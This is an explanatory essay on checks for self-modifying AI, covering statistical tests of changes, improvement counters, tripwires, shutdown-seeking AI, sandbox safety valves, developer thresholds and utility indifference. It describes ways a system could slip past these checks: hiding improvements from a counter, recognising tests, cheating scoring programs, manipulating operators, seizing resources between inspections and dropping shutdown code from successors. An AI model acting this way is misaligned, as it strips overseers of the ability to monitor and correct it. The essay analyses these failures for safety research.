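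To test a change to the harness, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the two versions' scores. The penalty is there because an agent that changes itself also changes the data it will encounter. The correct size of the penalty depends on how sensitive the data are to such changes, which nobody can estimate reliably while the agent runs. Sengupta therefore treats the safety of the whole method as unproved, although each statistical tool in it has a published guarantee.

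SEA also accepts a change if the corrected bound is below zero by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, fifty accepted changes could together lower performance by as much as 0.5, even if every test was right. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on this kind of decline, known as "bio-creep", in updates to medical software. Their own rule avoids it by requiring a strict improvement.

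The error budget is easy to get wrong as well. SEA's schedule divides the budget by about 3.39 and by terms that grow with the number of tests. Sengupta found that an obvious-looking version with 2 in place of 3.39 would use 1.69 times the intended budget, with no visible sign of the error.

On 52 programming tasks, SEA with GPT-5.5 solved 34 with most of its methods switched on and 29 with them off. The test for harness changes was not among those methods, because a round of it took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for the others combined. When Sengupta ran the test alone, it accepted no changes, so the agent worked exactly as it did in the run that solved 29 tasks. Yet it solved 36, the most of any configuration. Chance can therefore shift the result by seven tasks, which is more than the five-task gain from switching the methods on. These results don't show whether the methods helped,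 and they provide almost no evidence about whether the test makes self-modification safer.

### Changes that outgrow the data

A change can raise an agent's score and still make the agent worse at learning from new data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, later retitled *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, studied when this happens. They allowed the agent to change any of five parts:

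- its learning algorithm
- the family of models it can choose from
- its architecture, meaning how its components connect
- the computer it runs on
- the rule it uses to select and accept changes

The theory depends on the capacity of the family of models, measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern. For example, models that answer "yes" to every number above some threshold can give a single number either label, but they can't answer "yes" to 3 and "no" to 5, so their capacity is 1. Models that answer "yes" wherever a polynomial of degree $d$ is positive have capacity $d+1$.

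Suppose an agent has ten numbers, each labeled by a coin flip. A polynomial of degree 9 can match all ten labels, but it will be right only half the time on new numbers. If the agent then gets ten more examples and raises the degree to 19, it can match all twenty and still do no better than chance on new numbers. An agent that judged changes by their fit to known data could keep raising the degree forever without predicting any better.

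The guarantee at stake is that, for any desired accuracy, some number of examples is enough to learn the best model in the family with high probability, wherever the examples come from. Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the union of all the families it could reach has finite capacity:

$$\mathrm{VC}\Big(\bigcup_{H \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{reach}}} H\Big) < \infty$$

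Here $\mathcal{H}_{\text{reach}}$ is the set of families that the agent's changes could lead to. The first version of the theorem limited the capacity of each family separately, which isn't enough. If every family contained just one model, each would have capacity 0, but the agent could still fit any pattern of labels by moving between families.

Most of the other parts matter through their effect on this union. A new architecture matters if it changes which models are available. Once capacity is unlimited, no learning algorithm can restore the guarantee. Moving to an equivalent computer affects only speed, but moving to one with too little memory can make a learnable problem unlearnable.

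To keep the guarantee, they proposed a two-gate rule. The agent adopts a change only if the new model belongs to a fixed reference family with capacity at most $K(m)$, a limit that depends on the number $m$ of training examples, and if

$$\widehat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \widehat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

Here $\widehat{R}_V$ is the error rate on separate validation data, $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having, and $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest likely difference between the measured and true error rates of any model in the reference family. Suppose $\varepsilon_V$ is 0.02, $\tau$ is 0.01 and the old model's measured error is 0.30. The new model's measured error must then be 0.25 or less. Even if the old model's true error is as low as 0.28 and the new model's is as high as 0.27, the change still reduces the true error by 0.01.

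Because $\varepsilon_V$ covers the whole reference family at once, the agent can reuse the same validation data for every change without an error budget. But the designers have to fix the reference family and thresholds before anyone sees those data. Halving $\varepsilon_V$ takes about four times as much data. The rule also limits how many changes the agent can make. If the true error starts at 0.30 and no model in the reference family can get below 0.10, the agent can make at most 20 changes that each lower the error by 0.01.

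In simulations in the paper's first version, an agent that followed the two-gate rule accepted a few early changes and then stopped, with a test loss of 0.350. One that kept adding complexity ended at 0.409. In another simulation, the family was fixed and the agent could change how it learned. The rule ended training when the total size of the agent's learning steps reached a limit, much as a time-out would, and this kept the gap between training and test performance small. These results fit the theory, but the researchers had chosen the policy of adding complexity for its destructive behavior. The comparison doesn't show whether the capacity limit adds much to ordinary validation.

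Large neural networks are the obvious counterexample, since they often work well on new cases despite having far more capacity than their data seem to justify. The first version argued that a single oversized model may do well, but repeated expansion accumulates risk that no favorable tendency in the training can offset. The later version makes a weaker claim, which seems right, that without a capacity limit no guarantee holds for every possible source of data, but the agent may still learn well from the data it gets. The proof that an agent will destroy its own ability to learn also assumes that its utility function rewards extra capacity for its own sake, which designers could avoid.

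### Staying open to correction

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, applied the same reasoning to human correction. If people correct an agent with a few examples, the agent has to learn from them. An agent with a lot of spare capacity could memorize the corrections as exceptions, pass any test that reused those examples, and otherwise behave as before. Similarly, a polynomial of high enough degree can pass through ten corrected points and barely change elsewhere.

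The paper calls an agent "teachable" if it can still take in new human information after any sequence of changes it is allowed to make. An agent can lose this ability without resisting people at all. Suppose it learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and a series of changes reduces the weight on corrections from 1 to 0.01 because that raises its task score. The agent keeps improving at its task, but each correction now has a hundredth of its former effect. The paper reports a small synthetic study in which visible performance stayed nearly the same while corrections became less effective, but it doesn't claim to have shown this in deployed systems.

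Too little capacity can be as harmful as too much. A change that simplified the agent's models might remove what it needs to represent consent or deception, and corrections about these would then look like noise to it. The two-gate rule's upper limit on capacity wouldn't prevent this, so the paper also proposes a minimum ability to learn and some capacity reserved for future corrections. Before adopting a change, the agent's developers could give copies of the old and new versions the same small set of corrections, then measure how much each copy's behavior changes on related cases. Despite the paper's title, this is still a test of behavior, but it has the advantage of measuring behavior after a correction, which ordinary tests leave out.

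### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees require test data that represent the agent's later use. The image classifier's certificate covered only the fixed set of images that the program sampled from. An agent tested on tasks that take ten minutes may behave differently on tasks that take a week, and a sufficiently capable agent might recognize a test and behave well only during the test.

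Even with representative data, an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose a change makes an agent slightly better at most tasks but causes it to delete a customer's database once in a million. A test with 25,000 tasks has only about a 2.5% chance of including a deletion, and one deletion would hardly affect the average. The change would pass, and the agent would then delete about ten databases in ten million uses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't limit such catastrophic losses.

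The change must also be unable to affect the test. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer, which is another name for a protected core. The record needs as much protection as the evaluator because if a change reset the test count from 10 to 1, the next useless change would have a 2.5% chance of passing instead of about 0.05%. Successors raise the same problem if each starts with a fresh error budget. If an agent builds ten successors with a 5% budget each, the chance that at least one adopts a useless change could reach 40%.

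Defenders can reply that the protected layer is small and stays the same while the agent grows more capable. The layer also avoids the Löbian obstacle, because a fixed program outside the agent and its successor tests every change, so the agent doesn't have to prove that its successor reasons soundly. Sengupta points out that broken assumptions remove the guarantee, but the result it promised may still hold.

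Testing can also correct people's guesses about which changes will help. In one group of edits that SEA proposed, about half couldn't be applied to the code, apparently because the model had copied formatting marks along with the text. Stripping out the marks was the obvious repair, but it fixed none of the 34 recorded failures SEA tested it on, so SEA didn't adopt it.

Much of this reply is convincing for coding agents that have many realistic, easy-to-run tests and whose mistakes people can undo. But requiring a test before every change limits self-improvement, in addition to using more computing and missing some improvements. The agent can't use its existing certificates to justify improving the evaluator, and Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any change to it. If people have to supply that argument, they may again become the bottleneck that automated testing was supposed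 to remove.

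## Stopping at a threshold and letting people decide

With a proof or a statistical test, a program has to judge whether a change is an improvement. A less ambitious check would only detect that a system had changed a lot, or unusually fast, then halt it and alert people, who would decide whether it should continue. The program wouldn't have to predict what a change would do, and nobody would have to calculate a safe running time beforehand. But something would still have to measure the system before it became too capable to stop.

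### Counting improvements

EURISKO had no such check. Yudkowsky (2001) pointed out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that when Lenat first switched EURISKO on, the only safeguard was that it wasn't capable of runaway self-change. Yudkowsky thought the risk had been tiny, but found it disturbing that nobody seemed to have considered it. He proposed a rule called controlled ascent, under which "self-improvement should not outpace programmer guidance".

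In a primitive system, a counter could enforce the rule. It would go up by 1 for each new or improved heuristic, successful adjustment or discovery. If the system normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, a second piece of code would page the programmers, save the system's state and shut it down after 50,000 improvements within 24 hours. This code has to check the count after every improvement. An hourly check would be too slow, because a 2 GHz processor goes through about 7 trillion clock cycles in an hour.

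Yudkowsky also described a version that counts improvements since the programmers last confirmed that everything looked all right. It alerts them at 10,000. At 50,000 the system stops trying to improve itself but keeps running, and at 51,000 it shuts down. The gap between the last two limits allows for learning that happens automatically. The programmers could take a two-week vacation, since the system would normally make only about 14,000 improvements in that time. If it sped up to 10,000 an hour, they would have five hours to examine it before self-improvement stopped.

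The counter counts a brilliant new learning method and a slightly better parameter as one improvement each. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it would miss a takeoff that showed up only in the quality of the changes, or one that needed fewer than 50,000 of them. He still recommended it for every self-improving system because it was so easy to add. Most alarms would be false, but programmers would probably want to be present for any sudden jump.

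False credits like those H59 gave itself would raise this counter and stop the system early, which is only a nuisance. The dangerous changes would keep the count too low, perhaps by combining a hundred edits into one or by skipping the line of code that adds to it. Such changes could also persist, because versions that register fewer improvements run longer.

Yudkowsky expected a more capable system to remove the counter by accident, mistaking it for a bug. He argued that once an AI can understand all its own code, controlled ascent has to be one of its goals. His AI values self-improvement because it expects this to make it more beneficial later. Past 50,000 unreviewed improvements, it would expect further growth to do more harm than good, so in his illustration the value of that growth drops from +1,000 to −100. Past 51,000, it drops to −10,000. The AI still values the improvements it has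 already made, so it has no reason to undo them. For an AI of intermediate ability, he would add a backup in ordinary code that shuts it down at 51,050.

This goal may work only in AIs that don't need it. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to work out for itself why it should wait would probably be safe at any speed. He hoped that a less sophisticated AI could accept the programmers' word that it was fallible and should sometimes slow down. That requires an AI that treats its own goals as possibly mistaken, which is much harder to build than a counter.

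### Tripwires

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the more general idea of a tripwire, which runs diagnostic tests on an AI, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts it down at signs of danger. The programmers can then study the recordings, change the AI or its surroundings, and either restart it or abandon the project. Bostrom distinguished tripwires by what they monitor:

- **Behavior.** Detectors look for attempts to break out of confinement. The designers might also install a fake internet connection that shuts the AI down if it tries to use it.
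- **Ability.** Frequent automatic tests measure the AI's skills. If it improves unexpectedly fast or gets close to a dangerous level, the tripwire slows or pauses it.
- **Content.** The tripwire inspects the AI's internal processes. It might halt the AI if the stored representation of its final goals changes, or if it first forms an intention to deceive.

Yudkowsky's counter is an ability tripwire, although it counts changes instead of testing skills. A content tripwire would suit self-modification well, because it could catch a change of goals before the new goals affected anything. But people have to be able to read the stored goals. Bostrom noted that this may not be feasible for some neural networks, which spread information across the whole network. Most of today's leading AI systems are large neural networks.

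Bostrom recommended using tripwires while an AI is in development, but doubted that they would contain a full superintelligence, which might get around any device people could invent. He also stressed that a tripwire's value depends on what people do when it goes off. If they make a small repair and restart the AI, they may have removed only the symptom that set off the tripwire.

The AI can also become dangerous between two checks. In *Superintelligence 13*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one participant proposed an AI that halts for instructions whenever it is 99.95% sure that it has improved its objective by at least 1%. Each step would be small, so people could stop it before it did much harm. Another participant replied that a harmless strategy might work only up to some level. Suppose an AI can increase paperclip production by up to 40.5% by running its factory better, and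 can go further only by seizing other factories. It would pass forty inspections, then change strategy and do the damage before the next one at 41%. Inspecting the AI's plans as well as its results would help, if people can understand those plans.

### An AI whose goal is to be shut down

An AI may have a reason to avoid setting off tripwires like these. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposed removing that reason by giving the AI only one final goal, to be shut down. Its designers would put obstacles between it and shutdown, and remove them in return for useful work.

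Designers worried about hacking could put the shutdown button in a safe whose lock takes advanced code-breaking to open, and promise to open the safe once the AI finishes its tasks. An AI that can't crack the lock does the tasks. If it learns to crack the lock, it opens the safe and switches itself off instead of using its new ability against people. For an AI that isn't supposed to have internet access, the designers could put the shutdown instructions on a website.

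The AI's goal thus leads it to set off the tripwire, so nobody has to recognize the dangerous ability from outside, and the AI has no reason to hide it. The AI can also try the lock whenever it gains an ability that might open it, without waiting for the next scheduled test.

Goldstein and Robinson also argued that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as using less than a set amount of computing power, and easier to reward. But a trained AI might come to value pressing the shutdown button, and disconnect it to keep pressing. To address this, they suggested penalizing the AI for every step it runs. At −1 per step, an AI that runs for another 100 steps loses 100 points, and it can avoid the loss only by actually stopping.

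The other advantage concerns over-verification, the problem of the AI that keeps recounting its paperclips. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking whether it succeeded, and one that is still thinking can be sure it hasn't shut down yet, at least if shutdown means it no longer exists. It might still spend too long preparing to shut down, perhaps by disabling anyone who could interfere. Goldstein and Robinson replied that such an attempt could provoke people into blocking its goal, so trying to press the button would usually be more reliable. That seems right for an AI with easy access to the button, but less so for one that faces a strong obstacle.

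### Manipulation and other objections

A shutdown-seeking AI that can't open the safe might get people to switch it off instead. It could ask persuasively, produce disturbing pictures or do something so harmful that its operators have to shut it down. Earlier researchers rejected shutdown as a goal for this reason and looked for a way to make an AI indifferent to being shut down.

Indifference to shutdown is hard to achieve. Suppose an AI has no preference between a run that ends today and one that lasts a year. If the longer run becomes slightly better, say because it includes one more useful task, an ordinary decision-maker will prefer it and have a reason to protect itself. If the shorter run improves instead, the AI has a reason to get itself switched off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems along these lines, which suggest that agents meeting some seemingly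 innocent conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so.

Goldstein and Robinson accepted that their AI, whose goal is to be shut down, would have a reason to manipulate people, but thought that designers could make manipulation a poor way to reach that goal. One method is to shut the AI down slowly when it misbehaves. Suppose the AI prefers to be off sooner, and its work would get it switched off in ten hours while misbehaving would do so in one. It does better to misbehave. But if the operators respond to misbehavior by immediately cutting its computing power until it can do almost nothing, then wait 20 hours before switching it off, it does better to work.

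Goldstein and Robinson also argued that this is a safe way to fail, because the designers can switch the AI off, learn from the mistake and try again. This is convincing when the misbehavior is a disturbing picture, but much less so when the first attempt is an attack on a power grid. The proposal seems better suited to laboratory tests, and they suggested that developers could test their methods on shutdown-seeking AIs and later build AIs with other goals. But the AIs that people finally use would then lack the tripwire.

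If the AI can modify itself, its goal may encourage the self-improvement that the tripwire should detect. If 10 days of self-improvement would let it open the safe and its assigned work would take 100 days, it should improve itself. Goldstein and Robinson doubted that this makes it more dangerous than other AIs, since greater abilities help with almost any goal, and this AI would use them only to switch itself off. They wanted the assigned work to be the easiest route to shutdown, and any other route to require a large leap in ability.

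Successors are harder to deal with. An AI that must produce a certain number of paperclips before it may shut down could build helpers to speed up the work. Goldstein and Robinson argued that the AI would have the same reasons as a human designer to make its helpers safe, and so might give them the shutdown goal too. But the AI needs its helpers to be safe only until it stops, like an agent whose objective ends at a deadline.

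The tripwire also depends on successful training. If the AI ended up with some other goal, it would leave the safe alone even if it could open it. People therefore can't tell from an untouched safe whether the AI lacks the ability or the goal. They could sometimes leave the button within easy reach to see whether the AI presses it, but a strategic AI might press it to pass the test. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledged that their proposal doesn't solve this problem or the problem of an AI whose goals change later.

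### Two boxes and a conditional guarantee

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), Conitzer places the shutdown button between two sandboxes, which are software barriers around the AI. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is made weak enough that an AI approaching the dangerous level of ability could break out and reach the button. The AI's main goal is to shut down quickly without affecting the world much. If it can't shut down, its second goal is to help people through a restricted channel, such as text.

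Every dangerous ability needs its own way out of the inner sandbox. If the only way out is hacking, an AI that is bad at hacking but very good at persuasion stays inside, where it can still persuade the people it talks to. Conitzer suggested adding puzzles about what other people think and know, which should be easier than manipulating someone. The best puzzles would be ones that an AI solves either at once or never, since people might come to depend on an AI that takes five years to find the button.

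Conitzer also worked out what a safety proof would have to assume. Describe an AI by a list of its abilities, and let $c$ be any dangerous list. For each $c$ there must be a strictly lower list $a$ that is enough to escape the inner sandbox, and four things have to be true:

1. Any AI at or above $a$ can escape the inner sandbox.
2. People build and finish evaluating an AI with abilities $b$ between the two, so that $a < b < c$, before trying anything stronger.
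3. That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. People then stop building stronger AIs.

Under these assumptions, nobody builds an AI with dangerous abilities, because an earlier one shuts itself down and its makers stop there. Conitzer called the assumptions strong and meant them to show where the plan could fail. The second rules out large jumps in ability. The fourth may be the least realistic. When a useful AI shuts itself down, its owners will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, and each repair moves the tripwire closer to the dangerous level of ability.

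### How often to check

How often people need to check depends on how fast the system's capability grows. Suppose capability is measured by a single score that starts at 1 and doubles every 120 days. After $t$ days the score is $2^{t/120}$, so between monthly checks it grows by a factor of at most $2^{30/120}$, or about 1.19. If the tripwire is set at 80% of the dangerous level, a monthly check would always find that the score had crossed the tripwire before it reached the dangerous level.

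Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first takes 120 days, the second 60 and the third 30, so three are complete by day 210. All the rest, however many, fit into the next 30 days. A smooth curve through these points is

$$C(t) = \frac{240}{240 - t}$$

| Day | Steady doubling | Each doubling takes half as long |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 120 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 180 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
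| 210 | 3.36 | 8.00 |
| 225 | 3.67 | 16.00 |
| 240 | 4.00 | no limit |

A monthly check at day 210 reads 8, and by the next one the score has passed every possible threshold. No real system could improve without limit, but one could still improve enough between checks for the next one to come too late. More frequent checks only postpone the problem, since a daily check would still miss everything that happened on the last day. Yudkowsky's counter avoids this problem by checking after each improvement, so a system that improves faster gets more frequent checks.

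The speed of the response also matters. If the system halts at a score of 8, people can take as long as they like to review it, but if it keeps running on the accelerating curve, its score will reach 15 by the end of a two-week review. If an AI can escape Conitzer's inner sandbox at 8 and becomes dangerous at 12, its developers have 70 days to test a version between those scores with steady doubling, but only 10 days on the accelerating curve.

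Current evidence favors steady doubling, after an earlier increase in speed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. It calls this the model's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put the recent figure at roughly four months. If the first doubling had taken 196 days and each later one had taken half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would have fit within 392 days. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests into one index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier estimate of 15.

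This isn't strong evidence that the pace will stay steady. The two columns in the table barely differ for the first 120 days, so an acceleration that had just begun might not show yet. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models have reached that range. A developer that wants protection against both possibilities would have to halt before each check and check more often as progress speeds up.

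### Thresholds that developers hold

Developers also set thresholds outside the model, in written policies. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to take certain precautions if its AI shows a stated ability. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a policy research institute, proposed pairing such tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests of an ability that anyone could run in principle. For biological weapons, such a test might have an AI guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making one. It is reassuring if an AI fails an easier test, but an AI that passes may still be far from having the dangerous ability. A comparable test for self-improvement might have an AI develop a better successor without human help, which would be expensive and might itself be dangerous.

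The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. This requires stronger security. A model reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this could be a research agent better than human scientists, or several months in which each generation of progress takes about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified good enough safeguards. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so these definitions may change.

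Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration in progress. Like OpenAI's second sign of "Critical", this takes time to confirm. If capability normally doubles every 120 days and now doubles every 60, six months of measurements would make the acceleration clear, but by then capability would be eight times as high. OpenAI's figures also allow for substantial progress during the wait, because three months is about three four-week generations. A company that waits for these signs therefore confirms the change only after it has happened. It also has to determine how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than from extra staff or computers.

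A two-day workshop with 20 participants produced two further thresholds, which Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) described in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*. AI agents cross the first when they automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. By the workshop's definition, this means the company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in software research than by laying off half its researchers and software engineers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and made safe. They should also have tools that detect agents misusing large amounts of computing power, for example to carry out unauthorized training runs.

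AI agents cross the second threshold if they could quickly improve themselves or other AIs to a catastrophic level, for example within a year. They must be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing power used to train leading models, and with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. By this point, developers should be rapidly telling their governments about new dangers and be able to prevent both outside attackers and the AIs themselves from stealing the software.

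Clymer and colleagues called these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They bind no one, and nothing stops automatically when an AI crosses them. The measures should be ready before then, because most take more than two years to prepare. Preparing early makes sense, but it requires forecasting when an AI will cross the threshold, which a tripwire was supposed to make unnecessary.

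As of early October 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced that a model has crossed one of its self-improvement thresholds. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reported in September that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. That is evidence of progress toward "High", but to show that the system had reached it, OpenAI would also have to show how much the system helps its researchers overall. No published figure shows whether the workshop's first threshold has been crossed either. A company can count the code its AI writes, but to apply that threshold it would have to estimate what it would lose without AI and what it would lose without half its staff.

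Crossing a threshold may not lead to a halt. *Superintelligence 13* raises the problem that tripwires may only stall an AI, letting someone less careful overtake it with an unrestricted one. Companies face the same problem. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable if a pause by one company would only put a less careful one in front. But it means that whether people use the stop they designed can depend on a competitor's progress, which has nothing to do with whether the AI is safe.

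### When the system affects its own reading

A developer that is willing to stop at a threshold still needs a reliable way to tell when its system has reached it, and the system's behavior can make this difficult. METR's June 2026 time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated, and METR didn't consider the figures robust.

How evaluators count cheating can determine whether a tripwire fires. Suppose the tripwire is set at a time horizon of eight hours, and a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take people eight hours. It solves 40 properly, fails 40, and gets the other 20 marked correct by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. If evaluators count the cheating as success, the model passes 60% of the time, so its horizon is longer than eight hours and the tripwire fires. If they count it as failure, the model passes 40%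 of the time, so its horizon is shorter and the tripwire doesn't fire. If they leave those attempts out, it passes 40 of 80, and its horizon is exactly eight hours.

Counting the cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants to know how much useful work the model can do. For a tripwire, it seems to understate the model's ability, because finding and exploiting the flaw took some skill, and the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Evaluators could report the score with cheating counted as failure and as success, and use the higher figure for the tripwire. They could also fix the scoring program and run the tasks again.

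Anthropic's index of research automation raises a different problem because, as the company noted, its own models made the ratings. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The models may have rated the work well, and people could hardly read so many records themselves. But whether Claude "led" a piece of research is a matter of judgment, and models may be too generous or too strict about work by other versions of themselves.

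The comparison over time would be even less reliable if a newer model rated the later work, because part of the difference could come from the new rater, as it could when an agent rewrites its own scoring code. Having one fixed model rate the records from both months would avoid this problem, but any bias in that model would still affect both sets of ratings. People would therefore also need to rate a random sample before seeing the model's ratings.

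## The case that no built-in check lasts

A built-in check needs something that the agent either can't change or has no reason to change. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky doubted that designers could count on having something the agent can't change. He worked from the assumption that people can't constrain an advanced AI by force.

### Planning for barriers to fail

Yudkowsky planned for an AI that might become superintelligent within weeks or hours and could hide its thoughts. He called this assumption conservative in the engineer's sense. A conservative design for a toll bridge allows for ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks, whereas a conservative revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic. A design that is safe under his assumption should also be safe in an AI that runs traffic lights, but the reverse may not hold.

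If barriers can't hold the AI, safety depends on the AI's own decisions. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite itself should treat each line of its code as evidence that a programmer thought the line was a good idea. Writing a craving for ice cream into the code would then work no better than typing at the console that the AI ought to have one. If the AI sees no good reason for a line, it will eventually remove the line. A safeguard therefore needs a reason that the AI accepts, preferably one that would lead it to rebuild the safeguard if somebody deleted it.

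Yudkowsky's example was a rule against hiding anything from the programmers. The AI's goals may contain mistakes, and the programmers can correct only what they can see. A later version that wanted to hide something would probably be faulty, so the present version has a reason to help build a log that later versions can't alter. He expected an AI without human self-regard to agree, because it would judge its own untested code as it would judge another AI's.

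Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) drew the same conclusion in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted safety to be part of what an AI prefers, rather than a constraint that an extra conscience module imposes against its preferences. They pointed out that Gandhi would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people. An AI that values what a check protects should likewise refuse to remove the check, provided it can foresee what each change will do.

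The assumption makes sense as a design margin but is weaker as a forecast, because an agent with limited abilities has limited options. If it can't find a flaw in the processor's privilege levels, it can't rewrite protected memory, even if its goals favor doing so. Yudkowsky's own log depends on storage that a faulty later version of the AI can't alter, so his design uses a barrier too, though the AI helps to build it.

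### A shutdown button that the agent accepts

Persuading an AI to accept correction is hard to turn into mathematics. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, tried to do so for the simplest correction, a shutdown button. They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, and looked for a utility function that would meet five requirements:

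1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds subsystems and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The fourth requirement includes the versions that the agent creates by modifying itself.

Let $U_N$ be the utility function for normal work and $U_S$ one that rewards a safe shutdown. The obvious way to combine them is to use $U_S$ if someone presses the button and $U_N$ if nobody does. If the work is worth 100 and a safe shutdown is worth 0, the agent will spend resources to keep people from pressing the button. If a safe shutdown is worth 200, it will spend resources to get the button pressed. Setting both at 100 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change.

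Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, keeps the two sides equal by adding a correction $f$ that depends on what the agent does. In the version that Soares and colleagues studied, the agent takes an action $a_1$, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a second action. Its utility is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if someone does} \end{cases}$$

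where

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Once someone has pressed the button, $f$ is fixed, so the agent does best by shutting down safely. Before that, it expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up any of its normal utility to change the chance of a press.

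### Why the agent doesn't pass the button on

Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It can include a function that stops the machines when someone presses the button. Writing this function takes time and lowers the project's value from 100 to 99. $U_S$ is 0 if someone presses the button and the machines stop, and −1,000 if the machines carry on unsupervised.

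| | With stop function | Without stop function |
|---|---|---|
| $U_N$ if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| $U_S$ if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction $f$ | 99 | 1,100 |
| Utility after a press, $U_S + f$ | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves the function out. An accident doesn't lower its overall utility, because the correction makes up for the loss. It would do the same even if the accident were a thousand times worse or a press were almost certain. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent will accept any loss in $U_S$ for even the smallest gain in $U_N$.

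Without the correction, the agent would write the function. If the chance of a press is 10%, its expected utility is 89.1 with the function and −10 without it. But the agent would then give up as much as 9.9 in utility to disable the button. The correction removes the agent's reason to disable the button, but also its reason to keep the button working.

An indifferent agent therefore has no incentive to remove the button, but it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to keep it. The same applies to its shutdown code when it rewrites itself. If each rewrite carries a 1% chance that the most convenient version lacks the shutdown code, that code has only about a 5% chance of surviving 300 rewrites.

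*Utility indifference*, an Arbital encyclopedia entry, includes preserving the switch through self-modification among the goals of this research. Soares and colleagues found that this conflicts with the fifth requirement as they had interpreted it. Before a press, their agent acts exactly as if nobody will ever press the button, so it can't put effort into preparing for a press. Telling it to preserve the button no matter what would bring back the over-verification problem. They noted that Armstrong's own version avoids the inheritance failure, but its agent acts on false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

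Another flaw in the formula is that it can give the agent a reason to get its button pressed when it has bad luck. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the correction raises the utility after a press to 10 as well. The agent now expects 10, so it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead do something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that people would press the button.

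Designers could add a penalty for building anything without a button. Soares and colleagues objected that the agent would then search for successors that the penalty's wording didn't cover. They compared adding the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. This objection is serious if the agent has a lot to gain from evading the penalty. In the building-site example, though, it gains only 1 point by leaving out the stop function. If looking for a loophole loses it 2 points, it does better to write the function.

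Defenders can also point out that the easiest way for an agent to make a helper is to copy itself, and an exact copy includes the shutdown code. This argument applies when an agent wants many workers like itself, but it is weaker for self-improvement, since a better successor has to differ from the original in some way.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes a more basic premise, that agents tend to avoid shutdown whatever their goals. It criticizes a mathematical argument for this premise by Turner and colleagues. It objects that showing agents avoid shutdown falls far short of showing they would pursue their goals to the point of catastrophe, that feasible technical solutions might remove the threat, and that a result about most ways of rearranging an agent's values is little evidence of how an agent with particular values will behave. The last objection seems right,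 since developers don't choose goals at random. But it doesn't solve the inheritance problem, which arises even if the agent doesn't mind shutting down.

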